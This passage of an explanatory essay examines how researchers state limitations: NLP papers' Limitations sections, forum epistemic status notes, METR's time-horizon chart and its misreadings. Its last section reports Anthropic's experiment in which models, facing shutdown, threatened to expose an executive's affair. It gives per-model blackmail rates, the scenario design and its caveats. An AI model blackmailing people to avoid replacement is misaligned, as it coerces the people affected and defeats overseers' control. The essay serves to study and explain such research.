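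The data also include few sections from before the mandate, about 77 from 2020 and 88 from 2021, judging by the published percentages. Small numbers alone cannot explain the trend, since a rate of 30% in 77 sections has a Wilson interval of roughly 21% to 41%, far below 65%. But authors wrote these early sections voluntarily, and those who did may have been unusual. Perhaps authors in 2020 wrote a separate section mainly when their method had a weakness that needed explaining. Once everyone had to write one, authors with less to explain would have joined them, and the average section would have changed even if no author had behaved differently.

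Researchers could separate these causes by looking for limitations throughout each paper, even when it has no limitations section, and comparing conferences with and without a mandate over the same years. If statements about limited scope increased equally at both, the mandate would be an unlikely cause.

### What comes before and after an admission

Much of the text in a Limitations section is about something other than limitations. Of the sections, 75.0% mention future work, 40.9% give an outside reason for a limitation, such as copyright law or common practice in the field, and 29.1% mention strong results. Only 5.2% explicitly warn against misreading the results or using the system too soon. In the invented office study, many authors would write "we tested one model", but few would add "do not take 30% as the rate in everyday use".

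Thaeprasit and colleagues also examined the order of these statements. Statements about future work are so common that they would often follow a limitation by chance. To estimate how often, the researchers shuffled the codes within each paper 2,000 times and counted again. The percentages below are shares of the non-limitation statements that come directly before or after a limitation.

| Statement | Position | Observed | Expected by chance |
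|---|---|---|---|
| Future work | After a limitation | 40.2% | 32.8% |
| Outside reason for the limitation | After | 19.7% | 17.0% |
| Steps the authors already took | After | 8.2% | 6.3% |
| Strong results | After | 4.5% | 11.8% |
| Strong results | Before a limitation | 17.5% | 11.8% |
| Future work | Before | 27.9% | 32.8% |

The researchers call it a "soft landing" when authors follow a limitation with future work or an outside reason. In the invented study, this might read "We tested one model, and we plan to test others". The researchers call it a "preemptive buffer" when authors put strong results before a limitation, as in "Our scoring software was right in almost every run, but it sometimes counted a moved file as deleted".

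Both patterns are real but modest. About 40% of the non-limitation statements that follow a limitation concern future work, compared with about 33% expected by chance. All the differences in the table are statistically significant, but the collection is so large that even tiny differences are. For example, explicit warnings made up 2.4% of the statements after a limitation, and the difference from the expected 2.2% was still significant.

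Readers also can't tell from the order of statements why authors chose it. Writers commonly put future work at the end of a section, and shuffling the statements undoes that ordering along with any attempt to soften bad news. Thaeprasit and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot confirm what the authors intended.

The buffer is most noticeable when authors admit that their method performed poorly. Strong results came directly before 23.3% of these admissions, compared with the 9.1% expected by chance. Authors may be trying to soften the bad news, but this may also be the clearest way to report a mixed result. If a method won on four tests and lost on the fifth, for example, readers need to know both facts.

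Authors are more likely to describe what they did about some limitations than about others. After admitting possible data leakage, they described such steps in 24.1% of cases, twice the 12.1% expected by chance, and mentioned future work in only 10.6%. The researchers counted failed attempts as well as successful ones. The pattern was similar for subjective human ratings and for work that others might struggle to reproduce. Describing these steps helps readers more than promising later research, because readers can then judge how much of the problem remains.

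### Could readers have found the limitations themselves?

A limitations section is most useful when it tells readers something they could not have worked out from the rest of the paper. *LimGen* describes a manual check for this in 60 NLP papers. The researchers judged that a reader could deduce the stated limitations in 12 papers, could partly deduce them in 35 and could not deduce them in 13, about a fifth of the total.

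Some of those disclosures may have had little value, because an irrelevant limitation is also hard to deduce. The same researchers judged the limitations fully relevant to the paper in 37 cases, partly relevant in 20 and irrelevant in 3, but the published totals do not show how relevant the hard-to-deduce ones were.

They also classified whether each section described a real constraint or a possible direction for future research. Their answers were "yes" for 15 papers, "no" for 13 and "partial" for 32. It is unclear from the heading, "Future work or Limitation", which of the two "yes" refers to, but either way more than half of the papers mixed them. This agrees with the larger study, in which three quarters of the sections mention future work.

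The two studies report different subjects as the most common, possibly because they classify limitations differently. *LimGen* sorts limitations by the part of the study they affect, and links them to the methodology in 41 of the 60 papers, to the dataset in 22, to the experimental setup in 17 and to the evaluation in 7, with some papers in more than one group. Thaeprasit and colleagues found limits of scope most often. A decision to use only one dataset could count under "dataset" in *LimGen* and under "scope" in their scheme.

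### What reviewers raise and authors leave out

Researchers have also looked for missing limitations in reviewers' comments. Al Azher, Mokarrama and colleagues collected reviews for 2,802 NeurIPS papers from 2021 and 2022. A language model extracted an average of 8 limitations from each paper and 10 from its reviews. Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori repeated the exercise in *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026) with 2,700 NeurIPS papers from 2022 and 2023. They reported 6 to 7 limitations per paper from the authors and another 10 to 12 from the reviews.

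The difference does not measure how many weaknesses authors concealed, because both studies combined the comments of several reviewers, who can list more problems than one team of authors. Reviewers also raise faults that authors can correct. Xu, Zhao and colleagues, who collected weaknesses from reviews of papers submitted to the ICLR machine learning conference, include problems with the literature review among their four main categories. Thaeprasit and colleagues found that only 0.6% of the NLP papers they studied mention that the authors may have missed relevant literature. But authors who learn of a missing paper can cite it, so they have no omission left to disclose.

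The counts depend on how a model divides up the text. The extraction found 6 to 8 limitations in a NeurIPS paper, while Thaeprasit and colleagues found about 3 in the limitations section of an NLP paper, largely because they counted kinds of limitation rather than individual statements. Human checkers confirmed that nearly all of the extracted limitations came from the original text, so the model seldom invented any, but it may have missed some.

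Neither study reports the overlap between the two lists, which would be a more useful measure. *Are We There Yet?* (2024) comes closer by comparing reviews with authors' stated limitations. Reviews by language models matched those limitations much more closely than human reviews did. Human reviewers may be raising points that the authors did not, or they may see no need to repeat limitations that the authors have already admitted, especially if the organisers have told them not to penalise such admissions.

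If language models mostly repeat the weaknesses that authors admit, they will help least with those that authors leave out. Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori describe the same tendency in models given only a simple instruction, and try to counter it by giving several copies of a model separate tasks, such as auditing the methods. The main results of both studies come from models released in 2024 or earlier, and newer models may find more weaknesses on their own.

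No study has yet compared reviews with Limitations sections at conferences where the section is mandatory. NeurIPS requires only a checklist, and Al Azher, Mokarrama and colleagues could not obtain reviews for the ACL papers they studied. With those reviews, researchers could check how many of the weaknesses that reviewers raised and authors did not fix appear in the published Limitations sections.

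## What does an epistemic status note tell the reader?

Forum writers who open a post with an epistemic status note choose what to disclose. ("Epistemic" means relating to knowledge.) They have no equivalent of the conference rules that let organisers reject a paper without a limitations section. Notes range from a single word to a description of the whole research process.

### From a tag to a paragraph

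The convention began as a way of labelling old texts. In *Epistemic State*, the blogger muflax (2011) wanted to keep texts after a change of mind, but worried that readers would think muflax still agreed with them if they were unlabelled. Tags on the site therefore showed whether muflax believed a text wholly, partly or not at all. The page that explains the tags is itself tagged "Epistemic state: believed", which gives muflax's current opinion but no reason for it.

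Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about statistics, psychology and AI, labels his essays with one of eight terms, from "certain" to "impossible", adapted from a list of words for expressing probability. He credits muflax with the idea in *About This Website*. Separate tags show how complete an essay is and how important he considers its topic. An essay can therefore be finished and important but unlikely to be right. Gwern thinks such an essay can be worth writing when its idea would matter a great deal if true.

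The eight terms cover separate bands of probability, so Gwern gives the claims in an essay marked "likely" a lower probability than those in one marked "highly likely". The IPCC's bands overlap, so its "likely" also covers all higher probabilities. A fixed scale therefore helps only readers who know which one the writer is using.

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, used ordinary sentences instead. He begins his 2016 post *It's Bayes All The Way Up*, about how the brain handles probability, with the note "Very speculative. I am not a neuroscientist", and apologises in case he has misinterpreted any of the papers. Readers learn from this that the mistakes may lie in his reading of the research, which they would not learn from the word "unlikely".

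By then the habit had spread to LessWrong, a forum about careful reasoning. Its developer Raemon wrote in *Epistemic Effort* (2016) that notes had reached "a critical mass of adoption". The Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss AI alignment, shares its posts with LessWrong, so the two sites share readers and habits. Writers on the Effective Altruism Forum, which serves a community trying to work out how to do the most good, also use the notes, though the forum doesn't require them.

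### What a note can contain

Suppose a member of the invented office-assistant team posts on a forum that other companies' models would also delete the file. A note on that post could include five kinds of information.

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the conclusion | I'm about 60% confident that other companies' models would do this. |
| Grounds | One model did it in 30 of 100 runs, and I assume that the others had similar training. |
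| Effort | I wrote this in an afternoon and didn't look for earlier studies. |
| Expertise and motives | I design tests like this for a living, so I gain if people think they matter. |
| What would change the writer's mind | If two other models never deleted the file, I would drop the claim. |

Notes usually combine a few of these. Raemon's note on *Epistemic Effort* covers effort and confidence. He had thought seriously about the idea for five minutes, spent 45 minutes writing, and was ">80% confident this is worth trying and seeing what happens". The figure is his confidence that the idea is worth trying, not that it will succeed.

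The blogger Devon Zuegel (2018), in *Epistemic statuses are lazy, and that is a good thing*, gives two levels of confidence: "High confidence about my own experience, mid-high confidence that it generalizes to others'." This is close to a scope statement, since it separates her own experience from the claim about other people. She adds that she dictated the draft and read it over once.

Some notes state limitations like those in research papers. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a writer with a year's experience in a junior consulting job said that a post about information security was based on five projects, each for a different client, and that work elsewhere might be quite different. A handful of other consultants had agreed with the post. Another forum writer admitted to motivated reasoning, meaning they were arguing for the answer they wanted. Such an admission warns readers that the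 writer may have left out evidence for the other side, though it doesn't show which arguments are weak.

None of these writers names a finding that would change their mind. Naming one would help critics go straight to the point the disagreement depends on. This item is also the hardest in the table to fill with vague modesty, because the writer has to commit to something that others could look for.

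### Confidence or reasons for confidence?

Forum users disagree about what "epistemic status" means. Some treat it as a longer name for a confidence level. Others say it refers to the reasons for confidence. On that view, "this is in the standard textbooks" is a good epistemic status even though it states no confidence level, because readers can decide for themselves how far to trust the textbooks.

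The second group's case is easy to see when two people disagree. Suppose one person says that a claim about physics is very likely true and another says that it is certainly false. An outsider who knows only their confidence levels can't tell whom to believe. Learning that one is a physics professor and the other has only thought about the subject at home largely solves that problem.

Defenders of the confidence reading reply that a definition circulating on the forums includes how confident the author is, how much reputation the author would stake on the post and what tests the thesis has passed. One defender also counted 12 sample notes and found that 10 mentioned how sure or unsure the writer was, though none gave a probability.

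The ambiguity goes back at least to Gwern, who writes in *About This Website* that his tags express "how well-supported the essay is, or how likely it is" that its ideas are right. The two can differ, since a writer may have little support for a claim that is very probably true, such as that a new restaurant will close within twenty years, or a great deal of research behind a forecast that is still close to even odds.

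Leaving out the reasons for a confidence level can also make several people's confidence look like more evidence than it is. Suppose a reader starts at even odds on a claim, and two bloggers each say they are 80% confident in it, which is odds of 4 to 1. If each reached that figure from separate evidence, the reader could multiply the odds to get 16 to 1, or about 94%. If the second blogger was relying on the first, the reader should stay at 80%. The reader can't tell these cases apart unless the bloggers say where their confidence came from. In an information cascade, people who defer to one another in this way can become more and more certain without anyone finding new evidence.

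Readers need to know the grounds for a claim more than the writer's confidence level, particularly if they don't know the writer. A confidence level is useful mainly to someone who knows how often the writer's past claims turned out to be right.

### Attempts to standardise the notes

In *Epistemic Effort*, Raemon proposed that writers report what they had done to check a claim instead of how sure they felt. He listed steps of increasing difficulty, from idle thought and five minutes of looking for flaws up to a randomised controlled trial. The steps in between were talking to people who could refine the idea, building a model that makes predictions, running some kind of test and reviewing the literature. He hoped that the easy steps would get people started and that seeing others report their efforts would encourage them to do more.

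Several commenters doubted that authors should report effort. One objected that five minutes of thought about economics from the economist Robin Hanson might be worth more than five hours from an average student. Raemon answered that readers who knew Hanson's record could give his five minutes more weight. He added that the usual notes were no better, since Hanson and a stranger could both write "pretty confident".

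Another commenter pointed out that people can put enormous effort into speculation without checking it against evidence, while a simple test may take almost no effort. He suggested a "falsifiability status" instead, on a scale from "trivial", for claims almost anyone could test in minutes, to "never". Raemon accepted the point about useless effort and edited his post to stress that the steps should lead quickly to tests. However, the suggested scale only describes how hard a claim would be to test, so it doesn't tell the reader whether anyone has tested it.

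Raemon also foresaw that people might meet the standard in name only, for example by trying something on a couple of people and calling it a randomised controlled trial. The authors who ticked every box on a conference checklist did something similar, but here no reviewer would check.

Two years later, Raemon (2018), in *[Feature Idea] Epistemic Status*, suggested adding a field to LessWrong's posting form. Writers could leave it empty or choose "exploratory", "my best guess" or "authoritative", and could add a comment. Raemon suggested this partly because of a recent post whose author sounded much surer than she was. She had explained that adjusting her wording to seem modest enough made it harder for her to think. A separate field would let her argue plainly and state her doubts once.

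In the highest-scoring comment, a user called quanticle supported the field only if writers could not enter free text in it. According to quanticle, muflax's tags and Gwern's scale had let readers compare posts, but Alexander's sentences had led others to use the note mainly to show off their wit. The complaint had some basis. *Epistemic status: poetry*, a satire on LessWrong, is a series of mock notes, including one in which the author claims divine revelation.

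One of quanticle's examples of an uninformative note was the single word "Casual". Another user, Adam Zerner, disagreed and said it told him that the author had done little research and was neither especially confident nor especially sceptical. Said Achmiz replied that such inferences depend on a shared culture, which he often lacked despite having followed the community for years. His objection seems right for a public forum, because a note that only regular readers can interpret is least useful to newcomers, who know the least about the author.

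Fixed options also have drawbacks. Vladimir Nesov compared them to a multiple-choice test on which every answer is slightly wrong. quanticle replied that writers lose nuance but readers gain a way to compare and filter posts. The user ESRogs asked whether the labels fitted a sample of existing posts, and Raemon acknowledged that he had not checked. Readers can compare and filter reliably only if writers use the labels consistently. "My best guess" could describe a hunch or the result of a year's work, so a reader who filtered for it would get both.

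### Reasoning transparency

Luke Muehlhauser (2017) set out a fuller alternative, which he calls "reasoning transparency", for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. It is meant to help a reader answer the question "How should I update my view in response to this?" His three main recommendations are that writers open with a summary that links to the supporting sections, show which considerations matter most, and state how confident they are in each major claim and what support they have for it.

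The last recommendation differs most from a note at the top of a post. Muehlhauser lists 18 kinds of support, and many of the differences between them concern the writer rather than the evidence. For instance, he separates studies the writer examined carefully from those the writer skimmed, and studies the writer feels qualified to assess from those the writer does not. A normal citation looks the same in all these cases.

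Some of his methods take only a few words. In a report on insomnia, he wrote "Supposedly (I haven't checked)" before a claim that one measure of sleep agrees well with another. The phrase would look odd in a journal article, but it shows the reader exactly which step is missing. Elsewhere in the report, he said that he had found about 70 systematic reviews and thought the list was fairly complete. He made this claim checkable in a footnote, where he said he was 70% confident that he had missed fewer than five reviews meeting certain criteria.

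He also recommends telling readers what the author believed beforehand. When Muehlhauser wrote a report on which animals are conscious, he warned that he had held his four main assumptions about consciousness before he began. He wrote that the investigation had strengthened them, perhaps because the arguments were good and perhaps because he was prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Without the warning, readers might have mistaken those assumptions for findings.

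One of his examples is an Open Philanthropy post on AI, which put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". The first figure was the organisation's best judgement, and the second was a lower minimum that it was prepared to defend more firmly. Another example is a post whose author says that his view rests on many undocumented conversations, so he does not expect to convince readers. He then separates the parts of his argument that readers can check from those they can't. This doesn't make the argument stronger, but it stops readers from assuming that the post contains the missing evidence.

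The method can take a lot of work. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, published a review of the Against Malaria Foundation with 125 endnotes and a source or other basis for nearly every substantive claim. Muehlhauser thinks this would take most analysts more effort than it's worth, and advises them to give details only for the claims their conclusions depend on. An analyst who follows his advice is still reporting on their own work, as the writer of an epistemic status note is, but critics have more to check because the admissions are attached to particular claims.

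### Objections and replies

The simplest complaint about these notes is that the term "epistemic status" can put off newcomers, who see it before they reach the argument. Some writers link the term to an explanation. A simpler solution is to drop the label and keep the note, since "Very speculative. I am not a neuroscientist" works just as well without it.

Some people object to having a separate note. Gordon Seidoh Worley, commenting on Raemon's 2018 proposal, argued that authors should write better and express their doubts in the text. He found that looking for words to match his confidence helped him work out what he thought. The author whose post prompted the proposal had the opposite experience, so this may depend on the person. For readers, a note can replace dozens of hedges with one clear statement. But if someone quotes a confident paragraph from the middle of the post, the quotation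 will show no sign of doubt.

A single note also works poorly for a post with many claims. If an argument needs ten independent claims and the writer is 90% confident in each, the chance that all ten are true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. "90% confident" at the top could be accurate for each claim but much too high for the conclusion. Claims in a real argument are rarely independent, so the drop is usually smaller, but readers can't tell how much smaller from one number. Writers can instead add a note to each section or, like Zuegel, say which claims each level of confidence applies to.

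In an interview on the *80,000 Hours* podcast, the journalist Ezra Klein raised another problem with percentages. He suggested that readers who see "60%" above thousands of words of forceful argument might decide that the writer is so rational and self-critical that they can believe all of it. Experiments on how people respond to stated uncertainty are relevant here, though they did not test epistemic status notes.

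Attaching the number to a specific claim answers Klein better than replacing it with words. Suppose a writer recommends a project because it has a 1% chance of preventing a disaster. Adding "I'm 60% confident" is confusing, since the writer has already allowed for a 99% chance of failure. "The case depends on the disaster being possible within ten years, and I'm 60% confident that it is" gives readers a premise they can dispute. Replacing the numbers with words would not solve the problem. A commenter on *Epistemic Effort* recalled that intelligence analysts gave widely varying answers when asked what probabilities they meant by words such as "likely".

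The most serious objection is that a note can give writers an excuse to publish weak work. Zuegel admits that she began using notes as "a hack in order to publish half-baked ideas". She had written a piece arguing that totalitarian government might make sense in a very small state such as Singapore. It was well researched, but she could argue the opposite just as well, and she left it unpublished for years. When a friend asked about it, she realised that she felt comfortable discussing the idea in conversation because she could say how unsure she was, and that she could do the same on her blog.

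Zuegel still defends the habit, arguing that not every thought needs polished prose. She says readers who can see how far she took an idea are less likely to be indignant about gaps and can more easily find the step they disagree with. She also thinks writers should be able to explore an odd idea without tying their identity to it, because a writer who has staked their reputation on a claim may take contrary evidence as a personal attack.

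Issa Rice's *Belief*, a page explaining similar tags on his own site, answers the objection by arguing that authors who could not mark a post as doubtful might not publish it, and that carefully qualifying every claim takes more work than some are willing to do. Since even poor posts occasionally contain a valuable insight, Rice thinks readers gain overall. He accepts that a tag only partly protects the author, since people may still draw conclusions from the decision to publish.

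These replies are persuasive for ideas that a reader can judge by following the argument. They are weaker for factual claims, where the reader depends on the author having checked. For those claims, the note helps only if readers notice it and lower their confidence enough. If they don't, the author escapes blame for an error that readers now believe. A writer who is unsure of a fact should therefore repeat the warning beside it.

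### Evidence that notes make a difference

The only evidence on whether notes change how people read, vote on or cite posts is testimonials, and these conflict. Zuegel says she has received a lot of positive feedback for her notes, while quanticle reported ignoring most of them. Muehlhauser says his advice is based on his suspicions and experience. Raemon thought a serious test of his idea would not be worth the effort and suggested informally surveying people who had tried it.

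*Epistemic Effort* also contains a little testimony about the effect on writers. Raemon says he had planned a two-paragraph post, then decided he should follow his own proposal. He spent five minutes looking for problems and added what he found, including the risk of token effort. This was the effect he wanted, but he had invented the method and was demonstrating it.

Comparing the scores of posts with and without notes would not show whether the notes help. Writers such as Zuegel add notes to ideas they are unsure of, so those posts might score lower even if the notes helped. Posts with notes might also score higher because people who write careful notes tend to write careful posts.

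A randomised test would avoid this problem, and Gwern has shown that one person can run such a test on LessWrong. He was studying whether one reader's stated opinion affects other people's votes. After publishing a post, he flipped a coin to decide whether his comment from a second account would report an upvote or a downvote, and he planned to record the post's score 30 days later. Writers could flip a coin to decide which of their posts get a note. They would also have to ask readers how strongly they believed the claims, because scores don't measure that.

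## How do AI safety researchers state what their results do not show, and are those statements heeded?

Only people who open a post see its epistemic status note. AI safety results are often repeated as a single chart or percentage, without the document they came from, so people can easily miss the authors' warnings. Researchers have tried to deal with this problem, for example, with two widely repeated results, a chart of the length of tasks AI systems can complete and an experiment in which language models blackmailed a fictional executive.

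### What METR's chart measures

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In March 2025 it introduced the "time horizon", which expresses a system's ability as a length of time. If a system has a two-hour time horizon, METR expects it to succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

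METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page that carries the current chart, describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Each AI system then attempts the same tasks several times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80% time horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is two hours and β is 1, the system reaches 80% only on tasks of 30 minutes or less.

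GPT-5, an OpenAI model, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning that it had an estimated 50% chance of completing tasks that take people that long. That figure does not give its chance of success on each individual task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

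### What the paper said and what people repeated

METR plotted each system's time horizon against its release date and found roughly exponential growth, from about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025. METR extrapolated the trend to forecast that AI systems will be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years. *interpreting the metr time horizons post* quotes the condition on that forecast, "If these results generalize to real-world software tasks".

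The paper also explained why the results might not generalise. According to Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, it listed five systematic differences between METR's tasks and real ones. For example, software could score every answer, no task involved working with or competing against other agents, and few tasks punished mistakes. METR also ranked tasks by "messiness", a measure of how closely they resembled difficult real work. No model it had tested succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin argues that METR should have made this its main result. That would have given readers a more modest view of what the models could do, although a low success rate doesn't by itself show how fast performance was improving.

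Many readers never saw the condition. In spring 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praised METR's paper for describing its scope carefully, but complained that METR's own blog and tweets had dropped the qualifications. Their piece, *The latest AI scaling graph*, quotes people predicting on social media that AI would soon do a reasonable job on most of the "messiest cognitive tasks" that take over an hour. None of the tweets they saw mentioned that a chart about software might not apply to other kinds of thinking. They add that the version of the graph that spread, with labels such as "count words in passage", did not appear in the paper, where the caveats were.

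Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes a related error, in which many people took the study as confirmation that AI capable of replacing most workers would arrive within five years. The article argues that the study offers little evidence about such AI, and that the evidence it does offer counts against the most aggressive forecasts.

Marcus and Davis also raised an objection that no scope statement could meet. They argued that the time a task takes is a poor measure of its difficulty, because counting the words in a passage takes longer when the passage is longer. METR now partly answers this on its page by requiring a task to be a coherent unit of work that people could not easily split among themselves, so a thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task. This deals with very long passages, but not with the broader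 objection that tasks of equal length can differ greatly in difficulty.

### Kwa's list

In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, published a note for METR on the limitations of the time horizon measure. He wrote that he still believed the core results, but that many people overstated the precision of the measurements and drew conclusions the evidence did not fully support. He also corrected misreadings of what a time horizon means.

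| Misreading | Kwa's correction |
|---|---|
| It can work alone for five hours | The five hours are the human labour it replaces, and AI systems usually finish much faster |
| The figure is precise | Claude Opus 4.5's estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes had a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| The figure applies to any kind of work | Time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight |
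| People can hand over any task under five hours | Some tasks are worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time |
| Doubling the time horizon would double the amount of automation | The remaining failures will probably be more complex and take people longer to fix |

Kwa also explains why METR cannot simply report a time horizon at 99% reliability. He estimates this would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, while the original paper used about 170 tasks in total. Nearly all the tasks would also have to be free of errors, because if 2% were broken, even a perfect system would score 98%, and METR would estimate every system's 99% time horizon as zero.

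Some items on the list are puzzles Kwa had not solved. For example, OpenAI found no correlation in a set of freelance programming jobs between how much a job paid and how often a model completed it. Pay should roughly reflect the hours a job takes, so this conflicts with METR's finding that longer tasks are harder for models. Kwa writes that he still does not know why.

The second part of the note sets out the conclusions he still stands by, which readers could not have learned from a list of limitations alone. He thinks the most important results were the long-run trend (time horizons doubling every six to seven months) and its extension to tasks of one working month in about 2030. He thinks the exact time horizon of any particular model mattered much less.

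The trend can be more reliable than the individual points because the points span a wide range. Kwa says it makes little difference whether GPT-2's time horizon was 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds, and a rough calculation with only the first and last models supports him. Going from 3 seconds to 50 minutes over six years takes about 10 doublings, or one every 7.2 months. Starting from 0.5 seconds takes about 12.6 doublings, or one every 5.7 months. A sixfold error in the starting point therefore changes the doubling time by only about a quarter, and the change would be smaller for a line fitted to all the models.

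This argument is weaker for short periods. According to Kwa, his colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out that METR had no human completion times for most of its longer tasks and relied on estimates. If those estimates were consistently too high or too low, METR could have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025.

In a later analysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the time horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for AI systems hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Equal distances on METR's chart do not always represent equal progress, so some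 of the changes in the trend's speed may come from the tasks rather than the models.

### How uncertain the estimates became

As models solved more of METR's hardest tasks, their time horizons became harder to estimate. In March 2026 METR published a post on how much its results depended on its choice of statistical methods. It had just lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20% after correcting a mistake.

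The post tests other reasonable choices on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the highest estimated time horizon, at about 12 hours. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. In another test, METR changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. The estimate fell to 9 hours, even though the model's record had improved. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve unusually shallow. Without them, the curve dropped more steeply and crossed the 50% line sooner.

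Most of these alternatives stayed within the very wide intervals METR had already published, so the post attributes most of the uncertainty to which tasks METR happened to include. But Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that readers had to hover over the dot for Opus 4.6 to see its interval, which ran from 5 to 66 hours. The dot was twice as high as the one for GPT-5.2, a model only two months older, and Lee thinks it did a lot to create an impression of accelerating progress.

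### Who took notice

Several journalists reported the caveats accurately. Lee wrote that nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact, and quoted METR's David Rein as saying that when METR called the measurement extremely noisy, "we really mean it". The journalist Derek Thompson also spoke to METR employees and described what he called major misunderstandings of the chart. He quoted another METR researcher, Sydney Von Arx, who had told *MIT Technology Review* that people were "reading too much into the graph" in several ways. These writers had asked METR to explain the chart, which most people who share a chart do not do.

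Other users of the chart continued as before. *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a spring 2026 feature in The Indian Express, describes investors studying the chart for signs that the AI boom was speeding up or slowing down, and AI companies competing for higher time horizons. Kwa had written that it made little sense to care whether a model was 10% or 20% above the previous best, but companies that compete to lead the chart do care about such differences.

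METR also put warnings closer to the chart. Its page, which went live in February 2026, lists common questions, and METR answers three of them with a plain "No": whether a time horizon is the length of time an AI can act autonomously, whether a two-hour horizon covers all intellectual tasks that take a person two hours, and whether an eight-hour horizon means AI can automate all jobs. In May, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

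METR's notice did not prevent alarm about the new figure. Marcus responded to the alarm in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, which includes an explanation of why the usefulness of a 50% success rate depends on the user. A programmer who checks every result can discard the bad ones, so a system that fails half the time may still be extremely useful. A company that sends the output straight to customers may need a success rate between 95% and 99.9%. The notice concerned the accuracy of the figure, so it could not clear up misunderstandings about what 50% means.

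People also kept extending the trend to kinds of work METR had not measured. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared such extrapolations with data from OpenAI and Google on AI use inside the companies. At 80% success, time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart using another index of AI capability were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap does not show that METR mismeasured its own tasks. Kwa had warned that most of them were better defined than real work and needed less background knowledge. That warning gave readers reason to expect a gap in this direction, though it did not indicate how large the gap would be.

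In November 2026 METR published an estimate of how much faster AI development had become at Anthropic. Infobae reported in the headline of *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) that the company's models are now advancing twice as fast as before. The third paragraph gives METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times and specifies that the estimate applies to well-defined tasks. Further down, Infobae reports that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal. Someone who read only the headline would not learn the range or the kind of task the estimate covers.

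Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions the same estimate in one sentence, describing the study as heavily redacted but giving no range. It attributes the whole factor of two to AI, but according to Infobae, METR estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration and warned that this share was very uncertain. Two news items, chosen because they covered the same study, can't show how the press in general treated it.

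### The blackmail experiment

The invented study of a model that deletes a file resembles an experiment that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published in June 2025. Anthropic gave 16 models the role of an assistant with access to a fictional company's email. From the emails, each model learned that an executive planned to shut it down that day and was having an affair. Given the same prompt, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose the affair in 96 of 100 runs, GPT-4.1 in 80, GPT-4o in 15 and Llama 4 Maverick in none.

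The researchers designed the scenario to produce blackmail. They repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave, and they closed off other solutions. For instance, the emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that nobody could reach the board in time. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's, no model blackmailed anyone. The results therefore show that many models would blackmail someone under particular pressures, but not how often those pressures occur.

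Anthropic put scope statements at several points in a long document. The highlights at the top say that Anthropic had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real use, and the introduction adds that it knew of no cases involving other companies' models either. The highlights also say that models misbehaved when this was "the only way" to avoid replacement or achieve their goals, so even someone who read only the highlights could learn that the scenario left the models no alternative.

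Anthropic explains the consequence of that design only near the end, under "Conclusions and caveats". It notes that real situations usually offer more options, so a model would be more likely to find another way or communicate differently. It also warns of a "Chekhov's gun" effect, named after the playwright's rule that a gun shown on stage should eventually go off. The prompts placed many important pieces of information next to each other, so the model may have been inclined to use all of them, including the affair, when it might otherwise have ignored those emails. In the same passage, Anthropic writes that the research "in no way suggested" that models tend to blackmail people spontaneously, which addresses the likely misreading more clearly than anything in the highlights.

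The first chart in the document also gives a stronger impression than the full results. It shows five models, all with blackmail rates of 79% or more. The chart of all 16 models, four of which had rates of 15% or less, appears much further down. The first chart's caption says that the setting was simulated and points to the full chart, but a screenshot of the bars would not include the caption.

Anthropic was less cautious about why the models acted as they did. It writes that the behaviour came from "deliberate strategic reasoning" and not from confusion or error. Its evidence is the reasoning the models wrote out before acting, but elsewhere in the document Anthropic warns that such text may not reflect how a model produces its output. It also says it is unclear how much of the behaviour came from a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning or suspicion of the setup. A reader who remembers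 the warning about real deployments could still be too confident about the models' motives.

### Artificiality as a caveat and as a finding

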